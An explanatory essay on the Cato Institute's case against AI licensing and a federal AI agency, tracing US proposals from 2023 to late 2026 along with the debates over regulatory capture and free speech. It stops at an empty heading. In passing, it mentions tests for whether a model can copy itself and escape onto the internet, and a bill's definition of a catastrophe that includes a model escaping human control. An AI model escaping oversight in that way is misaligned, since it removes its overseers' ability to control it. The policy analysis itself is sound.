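# The Cato Institute's case against AI licensing and a new federal AI agency

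## What licensing and agency proposals does Cato oppose?

The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. Its technology scholars oppose requiring companies to get the government's permission to build or release an advanced AI model. They also oppose having Congress create a new federal agency to give or refuse that permission. Both ideas entered mainstream American politics in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and came back in 2026 in several bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

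Cato takes few formal positions, so a handful of people have made most of its case against licensing. Jennifer Huddleston was its technology policy research fellow when she gave the House testimony *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), and she still writes about AI bills for the institute. David Inserra, a fellow for free expression and technology, wrote the briefing paper *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024). Juan Londoño is a technology policy analyst. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, works on the same questions and testified at *AI at a Crossroads*, a 2025 House hearing on whether the country needs a single national AI policy.

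### Altman's request

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman said government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" systems, as O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023).

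Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would write. Altman said he would form a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He said he would also create safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and have outside experts audit models against those standards.

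Altman offered two ways to decide which models the licensing regime would cover. The easier one was to cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to adjust that amount as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create a new biological agent, which is harder to write but closer to what people are worried about. Below the threshold, he wanted the law to leave alone small companies, researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify.

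OpenAI itself would have been above that line, so Altman was asking Congress to regulate his own company first. His defenders could take this as evidence of good faith. Free-market groups saw it differently, and Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* warned Congress against what it called Altman's "regulatory moat".

The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The phrase "FDA for AI" gets its meaning from this comparison. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted what she called "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Her position was probably the closest to Cato's.

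The licensing idea also had support outside the industry. The director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House committee the following month that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and to license AI software.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their own plan on 8 September 2023. It was a statement of principles for a future bill, and CSET lists its five pillars as follows:

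- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection for consumers and children

The licence would have covered companies that develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to the proposal's wording as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. These companies would register with the oversight body and give it information about their models. To get a licence, they would have to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose problems that arose afterwards, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). The body could audit applicants. The senators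 wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, so they had at least seen the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

The other pillars did not depend on a licence. The senators proposed that both the oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court, and that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect AI companies. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and chips from adversary nations. Developers would have to disclose what data they trained on and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Companies deploying AI in high-risk settings would have to provide safeguards for consumers, and generative AI aimed at children would face strict limits.

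### Four arrangements that go by one name

People on both sides use "licensing" loosely, and the word covers at least four different arrangements.

A *licence to develop* applies to the company, which may not do the licensed work without it and must stop if it loses it. Altman's proposed agency and the Blumenthal–Hawley body would both issue this kind of licence.

*Approval before release*, also called pre-approval or an "FDA for AI", applies to the model. Anyone may train one but needs an official's approval before putting it on the market.

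A *regulator without licensing power* writes rules, collects reports and fines companies that break the rules, but the developer decides when to release a model. If Congress adds an emergency power to pull a model, the arrangement starts to look like pre-approval. Officials would still have to justify stopping the model, whereas under pre-approval the developer has to justify releasing it.

Under *licensing of auditors*, the government licenses private inspectors instead of developers, and large developers must hire one. The 2026 bills call these inspectors independent verification organizations (IVOs).

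The proposals differ in what happens when the government fails to act, perhaps because the office has no staff or its officials can't agree. If developers need a licence to develop a model, they can't start training it. If they need approval before release, they can train the model but can't release it. If the regulator has no licensing power, they can release the model on their own schedule. If the law requires an audit by a licensed auditor and officials have not yet licensed any, developers can't meet that duty, and whether they may release the model anyway depends on how Congress drafts the bill.

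Cato's objections to requiring permission apply to the first two arrangements. Its objections to a new agency could apply to all four, though they are much weaker where the agency only reads reports.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley dropped the licence from their next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before deploying a model, developers would have to take part and provide whatever the department requests, or pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that refused to cooperate could not lawfully deploy, but the bill falls short of pre-approval because release would not depend on a good test result. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

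A year later the two senators were pressing their leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By then Kennedy had his own bill, for an AI "kill switch". Neither bill had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

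In June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, CAISI would license auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check it. The draft would also preempt state law by barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress was taking up a job that belongs to it, but left the details for later.

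On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. These thresholds spare small firms the heavier requirements, as Altman wanted.

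The July text also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its release, after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by the model or its escape from human control. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. An auditor that sees an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours but cannot itself stop the release.

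The bill would not create a licensing system for developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, complained that the July text lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The group also expected the auditing market to take years to set up, while preemption would begin at once and never expire.

The FRONTIER Act falls far short of creating the kind of independent agency proposed in 2023. Its regulator is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A single line in the definitions section creates the post, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* takes its title from that weakness.

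By December the proposals had become stricter, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it.

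The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this "a full-on licensing regime". The pre-approval requirement would put into law something close to the vetting that the White House was already doing informally in 2026.

The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify because it would regulate AI development and release without requiring anything called a licence. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards,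 and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. That power reaches further into development than anything in the 2023 framework, at least as the senators described it. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately.

| Proposal | Who needs permission | Regulator | Power to stop a release | Status, early December 2026 |
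|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers above a capability threshold | New agency | Refuse or withdraw the licence | Testimony only |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Sept 2023 | Developers of GPT-4-level or high-risk models | Independent oversight body | Refuse the licence | Statement of principles |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Nobody, but testing is compulsory | Energy Department | Only against developers that do not cooperate | Introduced; not enacted |
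| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Auditors | CAISI | No emergency power | Draft; partly reissued as FRONTIER |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Auditors | Under Secretary of Commerce | Temporary emergency orders | Introduced; sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No licence for developers; independent auditors | New Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models | Trahan's text; not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Developers, for each advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Withhold approval | Introduced 3 December |
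| SAFE AI Act | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | Commerce Department, with CAISI | Block release; limit capability growth | Discussion draft |

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors of any bill that has not passed by then would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The objections of 2023

Cato's scholars were making their arguments against these bills before most of the bills existed. The arguments appeared in the libertarian magazine Reason ten days after Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework, in *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023). The article treats the plan as a "license to deploy", which is closer to pre-approval than to the senators' own wording about developers, but most of its objections apply to either. It argues that licences have a history of cronyism because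 large companies can afford both the compliance costs and the lobbying that shapes the requirements. A licence would therefore protect the present leaders from competition and might push start-ups to sell themselves to one. The article also objects to a new agency, because AI is a general-purpose technology and its regulator could end up interfering in nearly every sector of the economy, with a greater risk of capture in a field that changes this fast. It cites Europe as a warning, since innovators there have to go to the regulator first and the region has produced few of the largest internet companies. It proposes finding out how far existing law already deals with the harms people fear from AI before writing anything new, and keeping the light-touch approach that the United States took to the early internet. Huddleston was still crediting that approach for the success of American technology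 companies in June 2026.

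## Would licensing protect large companies and slow new ones?

The charge of cronyism rests on an economic theory from 1971. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. Companies organise to get rules that keep out rivals because each of a few companies gains a great deal, while each consumer loses too little to organise against them.

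Cato applied this argument to AI less than a month after Altman's 2023 testimony, when Huddleston (2023), in *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy*, told the Commerce Department that licences risk "favoring incumbent firms and the current model". She added that keeping new businesses out of an industry does not necessarily make its customers safer, citing an essay on Stigler's lessons.

### From a fixed cost to a concentrated market

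The argument works only if each of its steps is true. To get a licence, a company needs lawyers, test engineers, security staff and a lot of paperwork. Most of that cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the company's sales, so a large company can easily afford it, while a start-up has to pay the same amount with far less money. A large company can also send experts to every consultation, and the requirements come to resemble what it already does. Some founders never start, and others sell to a company that already holds a licence. The market ends up with fewer independent firms, and those left have even more influence over the next round of rules.

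Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for developers with revenue below $500 million.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Everyone must comply | Only developers above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
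| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company loses half its revenue, while the largest loses a thousandth. No investor would back the smallest company on those terms unless they expected it to grow very fast.

The example leaves out delay, which could easily cost more than the paperwork. If a start-up spends $3 million a month on salaries and rented computers, a six-month wait for approval costs it $18 million before it has sold anything. A large company can sell other products while it waits. Delay adds this cost only when a developer must wait for an official's decision, so it is a much stronger argument against licences and pre-approval than against audits or transparency reports.

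### What a revenue threshold changes

Congress could address this concern by exempting small companies, as the draft Great American AI Act does. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes two tiers. The first covers companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish transparency reports and tell the government about serious safety incidents. The requirements for a safety framework and half-yearly audits begin only at $500 million in revenue.

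The $500 million revenue threshold removes the worst of the problem, because the $20 million and $400 million companies in the example pay nothing. But a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the whole cost at once. It would pay 2% of its revenue, 20 times the share the $10 billion company pays, though it would probably survive. Fines would also be a heavier burden for smaller companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte gives a maximum fine of $1 million a day. A month of fines at that rate would take 6% of a $500 million company's yearly revenue and 0.3% of a $10 billion company's.

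The threshold would also leave start-ups with some of the incentive to sell themselves. A start-up nearing $500 million can hire its own auditor and write its own framework, or it can join a company that has already paid for both. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security + Technology, makes a similar point about OpenAI's 2026 proposal. It calls the proposal's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. Khan thinks whether this protects incumbents depends on where Congress puts the threshold and who pays.

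A fixed threshold will also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, because it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The Great American AI Act draft sets the threshold ten times higher and adds the revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that CAISI's director would also recommend each year, starting by January 2028, whether to update the definitions. Sacks's complaint is fair, but it concerns drafting, which Congress can fix without giving up on oversight.

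Another reply is that frontier AI is already concentrated for reasons other than licensing. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion for the largest by 2027. A $10 million compliance bill would add only 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

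This reply weakens the claim that a licence would shut out many competitors, because few companies could afford to compete at the frontier anyway. It doesn't address the other half of the capture argument, that the licensed companies could influence the regulator. By Stigler's logic, five companies with a great deal at stake would find it easy to organise, and the regulator would depend on them for technical knowledge. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal CAISI would develop its measurement methods with the firms it measures, and that a body free to revise its own standards stays open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it".

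### What other licensed industries show

Stigler's evidence came from industries with little resemblance to AI. He compared the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s and found that they tended to be higher in states with many farm trucks and lower in states where trucks threatened the railways' short-haul business. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

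Airlines and AI both have a few large companies and high costs of entry, but the Civil Aeronautics Board could limit the number of competitors, and none of the AI proposals gives a regulator that power. After Congress ended those controls in 1978, new airlines such as People Express entered the market, even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to certify every airline and aircraft as safe. This history is good evidence against letting officials decide how much competition an industry needs, but much weaker evidence against requiring safety approval.

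There is better data on occupational licensing, the rules on who may work as a barber or an electrician, because states license different jobs. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring counties across state borders and found that licensing cut the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27%. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), put the net loss to workers and consumers at about 12% of the value an occupation creates. They also found that consumers valued licensed work more, enough to offset about 80% of the higher prices. That complicates Huddleston's point about safety, since buyers seem to get some benefit from licensing, though less than it costs them.

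These percentages don't apply to AI developers, though licensing would probably have an effect in the same direction. An occupational licence keeps people out mostly by requiring months or years of training, and established members of the trade often sit on the board that grants it.

Medical devices are a closer match, because the FDA must approve high-risk ones before sale. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the FDA waited about seven months (34%) longer than later applicants. Small firms were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that delay hurts companies with little cash. However, technical novelty explained little of the delay, and approval times fell substantially once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

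For now, that result supports Cato's objection to licensing frontier AI. Regulators have no agreed way to test for loss of control, or for the point at which AI systems speed up their own development, so the first applicants would have to wait while the office wrote its guidelines. The result also suggests that the objection should weaken as the tests mature.

### Permissionless innovation and the European comparison

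The worry about start-ups reflects a broader principle called permissionless innovation. Internet engineers, including Vint Cerf, used the phrase for the freedom to put a new service online without asking anyone. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who had once run Cato's telecommunications studies, turned it into a general doctrine in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that new technologies should be legal by default and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a product is safe before they release it.

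The main argument for the principle is that officials don't know enough to judge a general-purpose technology in advance. It has too many uses to list beforehand, and people discover most of them by trying. An official who reviews a model before release therefore has to guess at both its benefits and its harms. The public finds out if the official approves something harmful, but nobody learns what they missed if the official blocks something useful, so a cautious official will refuse too often. Huddleston makes a related point with the internet, which no single agency regulates. She expects that an AI agency would lack the expertise to judge all of AI's applications.

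If nobody can foresee all the uses of a model, nobody can foresee all its harms either. Trial and error works well when society can survive the errors and reverse them. Thierer allowed an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Huddleston leaves room for regulating applications with "catastrophic, irreversible, irreparable risks that are likely to occur". Most supporters of the 2026 bills would say they are trying to regulate catastrophic risk, so much of the disagreement is about whether the risk must be likely. A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start a pandemic would not meet Huddleston's standard for regulation, because 2% is not "likely", yet few people would want it released without a check.

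Cato's main historical evidence for the principle is Europe's shortage of large internet companies. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, documented this gap in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), reporting that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He partly blamed regulation, counting around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

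Still, Europe and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of regulation alone. Draghi also found that European venture funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that other causes explain most of the gap, including Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. The American giants were also already dominant when Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018.

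The comparison is also weak as an argument about licensing in particular, because Europe's internet companies did not need a licence either. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids member states to require prior authorisation merely for offering an online service. Some of the rules that applied after launch may well have helped hold these companies back, but the kind of permission that Cato opposes did not. The EU's AI Act requires checks on some high-risk systems before sale, but it dates from 2024, which is too recent to explain the gap.

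Studies of the GDPR avoid some of these problems because they compare the same market before and after one law. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely.

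Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covered 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of them left the market around the time the law took effect, and new ones appeared half as often.

The GDPR studies are the best evidence for Cato's position on start-ups, since they show a well-meant technology law favouring large companies within a week. Websites may have dropped small vendors simply to avoid legal risk, a possibility the fixed-cost argument leaves out. Hospitals and banks might treat an AI developer without a long compliance record the same way. But the GDPR is not a licence, and it covers businesses of almost any size, whereas the AI bills cover only a handful of companies. The studies therefore show what could happen if Congress regulated AI broadly, but they are much weaker evidence about a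 rule for five frontier labs.

### Do the large companies want licences?

In 2023 OpenAI, the leading AI company, asked for a licensing agency, and critics of licensing have used that fact effectively. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later backed away from the idea. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked him how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said "disastrous". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, contrasted this appearance with the earlier one. Altman now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and barely mentioned safety.

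OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, took a position between the two. It proposed that CAISI, once it had enough staff and expertise, should evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted yearly independent audits and federal preemption of state laws on the same risks. It said the framework should avoid "locking today's industry structure into law".

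One part of the proposal could still help entrench established companies. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A start-up still waiting for CAISI to evaluate its model could release it to the public after the deadline but might not be able to sell it to the government, while established companies with evaluated models could sell theirs.

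Anthropic moved in the opposite direction over the year. Khan reports that eight days after OpenAI's document appeared, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That comes close to pre-approval. By October Anthropic was circulating the draft bill that Sacks criticised, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that auditors could certify themselves and that states would lose much of their power over frontier AI. He thought the bill seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic later said it would revise the language preempting state law.

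The claim that incumbents want licences is out of date. It was true of Altman in 2023 and roughly true of Anthropic in June 2026, but in OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's later draft, both companies try to keep regulators from deciding what can be released. Both have consistently written proposals for their own regulation. Stigler's theory covers this too, because an industry that shapes its rules may prefer weak ones to strict ones. If capture produces weak federal rules that displace stronger state laws, the danger is too little regulation, and dropping licensing does nothing to prevent that.

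A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't settle whether the rule is good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how preachers and illegal sellers both supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers profited from those laws, but that didn't prove the preachers wrong. Altman's interest in a licence was a good reason for Congress to read the thresholds and test requirements closely, but it wasn't evidence about whether dangerous models need a check.

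### Open models as competition

Huddleston's more recent work looks to open-source models as a source of competition. Developers of these models, also called open-weight models, publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, Huddleston (2026) argued in November that policies preventing competitive open-source models from developing in the United States would ultimately make the American industry less competitive globally.

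Licensing is poorly suited to open-weight models. A company that loses its licence can switch off a model it serves through a website, but it can't take back weights it has published. A regulator that required models to be withdrawable would in practice be banning open release. It would also have little power over foreign developers, whose models Americans could still download, so most of the burden would fall on American developers of open models.

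Open models give closed ones substantial competition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, the eight top-ranked models on one leading index were all closed, but open ones trailed by only a few months and usually cost less. Businesses can also retrain open models and run them on their own machines. A dominant company can't raise its prices very far when customers have that alternative. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter praising open-weight models as a way to widen access and encourage competition, so large companies are divided on this issue too.

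The same openness creates the security problem. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Developers of closed models can screen requests and shut down accounts, but a downloaded model has no such safeguards, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe model to obey harmful requests. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety testing for all models but does not want to ban open ones outright.

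Testing every model would bring back the fixed cost that revenue thresholds are supposed to remove. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, a company with less than $50 million in revenue could train a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold and release it for anyone to download without having to file transparency or incident reports with the government. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed this exemption by dropping the revenue test for transparency reports.

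## Would officials misuse the power to approve models?

Thresholds can spare small companies the cost of a licence, but every company above the threshold still depends on an official's decision. Cato's political objection concerns the power this gives officials. A frontier developer spends heavily on a model before asking to release it, so an official can seriously harm the company just by not answering. An administration could use this power to punish a company it dislikes, demand favours in return for approval, or influence the answers models give users.

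The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects the power to approve models to grow, with conditions that might serve the public at first and the administration later. It points to China, where registration turned into licensing and the government can now veto AI products and their output. China's experience is a poor guide to what would probably happen in the United States, because the US has independent courts and a constitutional guarantee of free speech.

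A better example is President Trump's order in February 2026 that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company, according to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court, calls the sanctions retaliation and reports that a judge blocked them with a preliminary injunction.

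According to EFF, that dispute put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. But Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. Castro notes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the dispute would have looked much different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

### Is an AI model speech?

The objection carries more legal weight if AI models count as speech. Inserra, writing for the Cato Institute in June 2026, argued that "AI tools are speech" because they reflect their developers' views and choices and give users new ways to express themselves. In his 2024 paper, he described how Google's Gemini refused nearly all requests for images of white people, even historical ones, and blamed the values Google had built into it. But he thinks Google had every right to build it that way, since unhappy users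 could switch to another product in a few clicks. Switching wouldn't help them if a licensing office required the same values of every model.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping people from speaking instead of penalising them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds. The classic kind is a ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret study of the Vietnam War because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

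An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, under which people may speak once an official approves. Mark and Scher find that courts can accept one if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Some of these rules come from a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, who had to approve every film before a cinema could show it. The fourth safeguard could be a problem for an "FDA for AI", because a drug company has to prove to the FDA that its drug is safe. A law that copied this for AI models would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would violate the safeguard, at least if courts treated the models as speech and the tests as judging their content.

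Courts are less strict with rules that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court did not require the full set of procedures, but it did require adequate standards and a way to reach a court.

Nobody knows yet how much of this applies to AI. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, or on the output of language models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think it probably also protects outputs as the user's speech, but not as the model's own. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

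Inserra's claim is therefore too broad as a description of current law. But his argument can hold even if the law doesn't protect model weights, because an official who blocks a model also blocks whatever people would have written with it.

A court's answer would probably also depend on what the official tests for. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests are aimed at dangerous conduct, but they admit that the tests mostly examine text, so a court might decide that the tests restrict speech based on its content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They are less sure that every court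 would accept preventing loss of control over AI as a compelling interest, because the danger might seem too abstract.

Both of them want the government to restrict dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. These are reasons to be somewhat skeptical of their confidence that a licence would survive in court. Still, a test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack is very different from the rules on misinformation and hate speech that worry Inserra most, and he agrees that companies should stop their models from producing malware or instructions for bioweapons.

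### From an "FDA for AI" to voluntary testing

The White House came close to requiring approval for new AI models before release in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected partners. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which new models would be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The aim was to protect business and government networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

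Cato published a reply within days. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the post, *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026), Cato warned of censorship and regulatory capture. Cato attributed the plan partly to cybersecurity concerns and partly to a desire to retaliate against companies with dissenting views, and cited the Pentagon dispute as its example.

Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET had a more practical objection, which Encode reproduces. She said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that a barrier to release would only lengthen the time outsiders go without access to the models.

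The White House soon softened its position. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. On 21 May, Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order a few hours before it was due to start, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some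 in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

The security case for the order is fairly strong. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explains that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Early access gives defenders a head start. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those the new models might help, and few of them could afford a large security team.

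Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observed that the same section laid the groundwork for a mandatory system. Section 5 also weakens the disclaimer by leaving all of the agencies' existing legal powers intact and giving companies no right to enforce the order in court.

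### The June export controls

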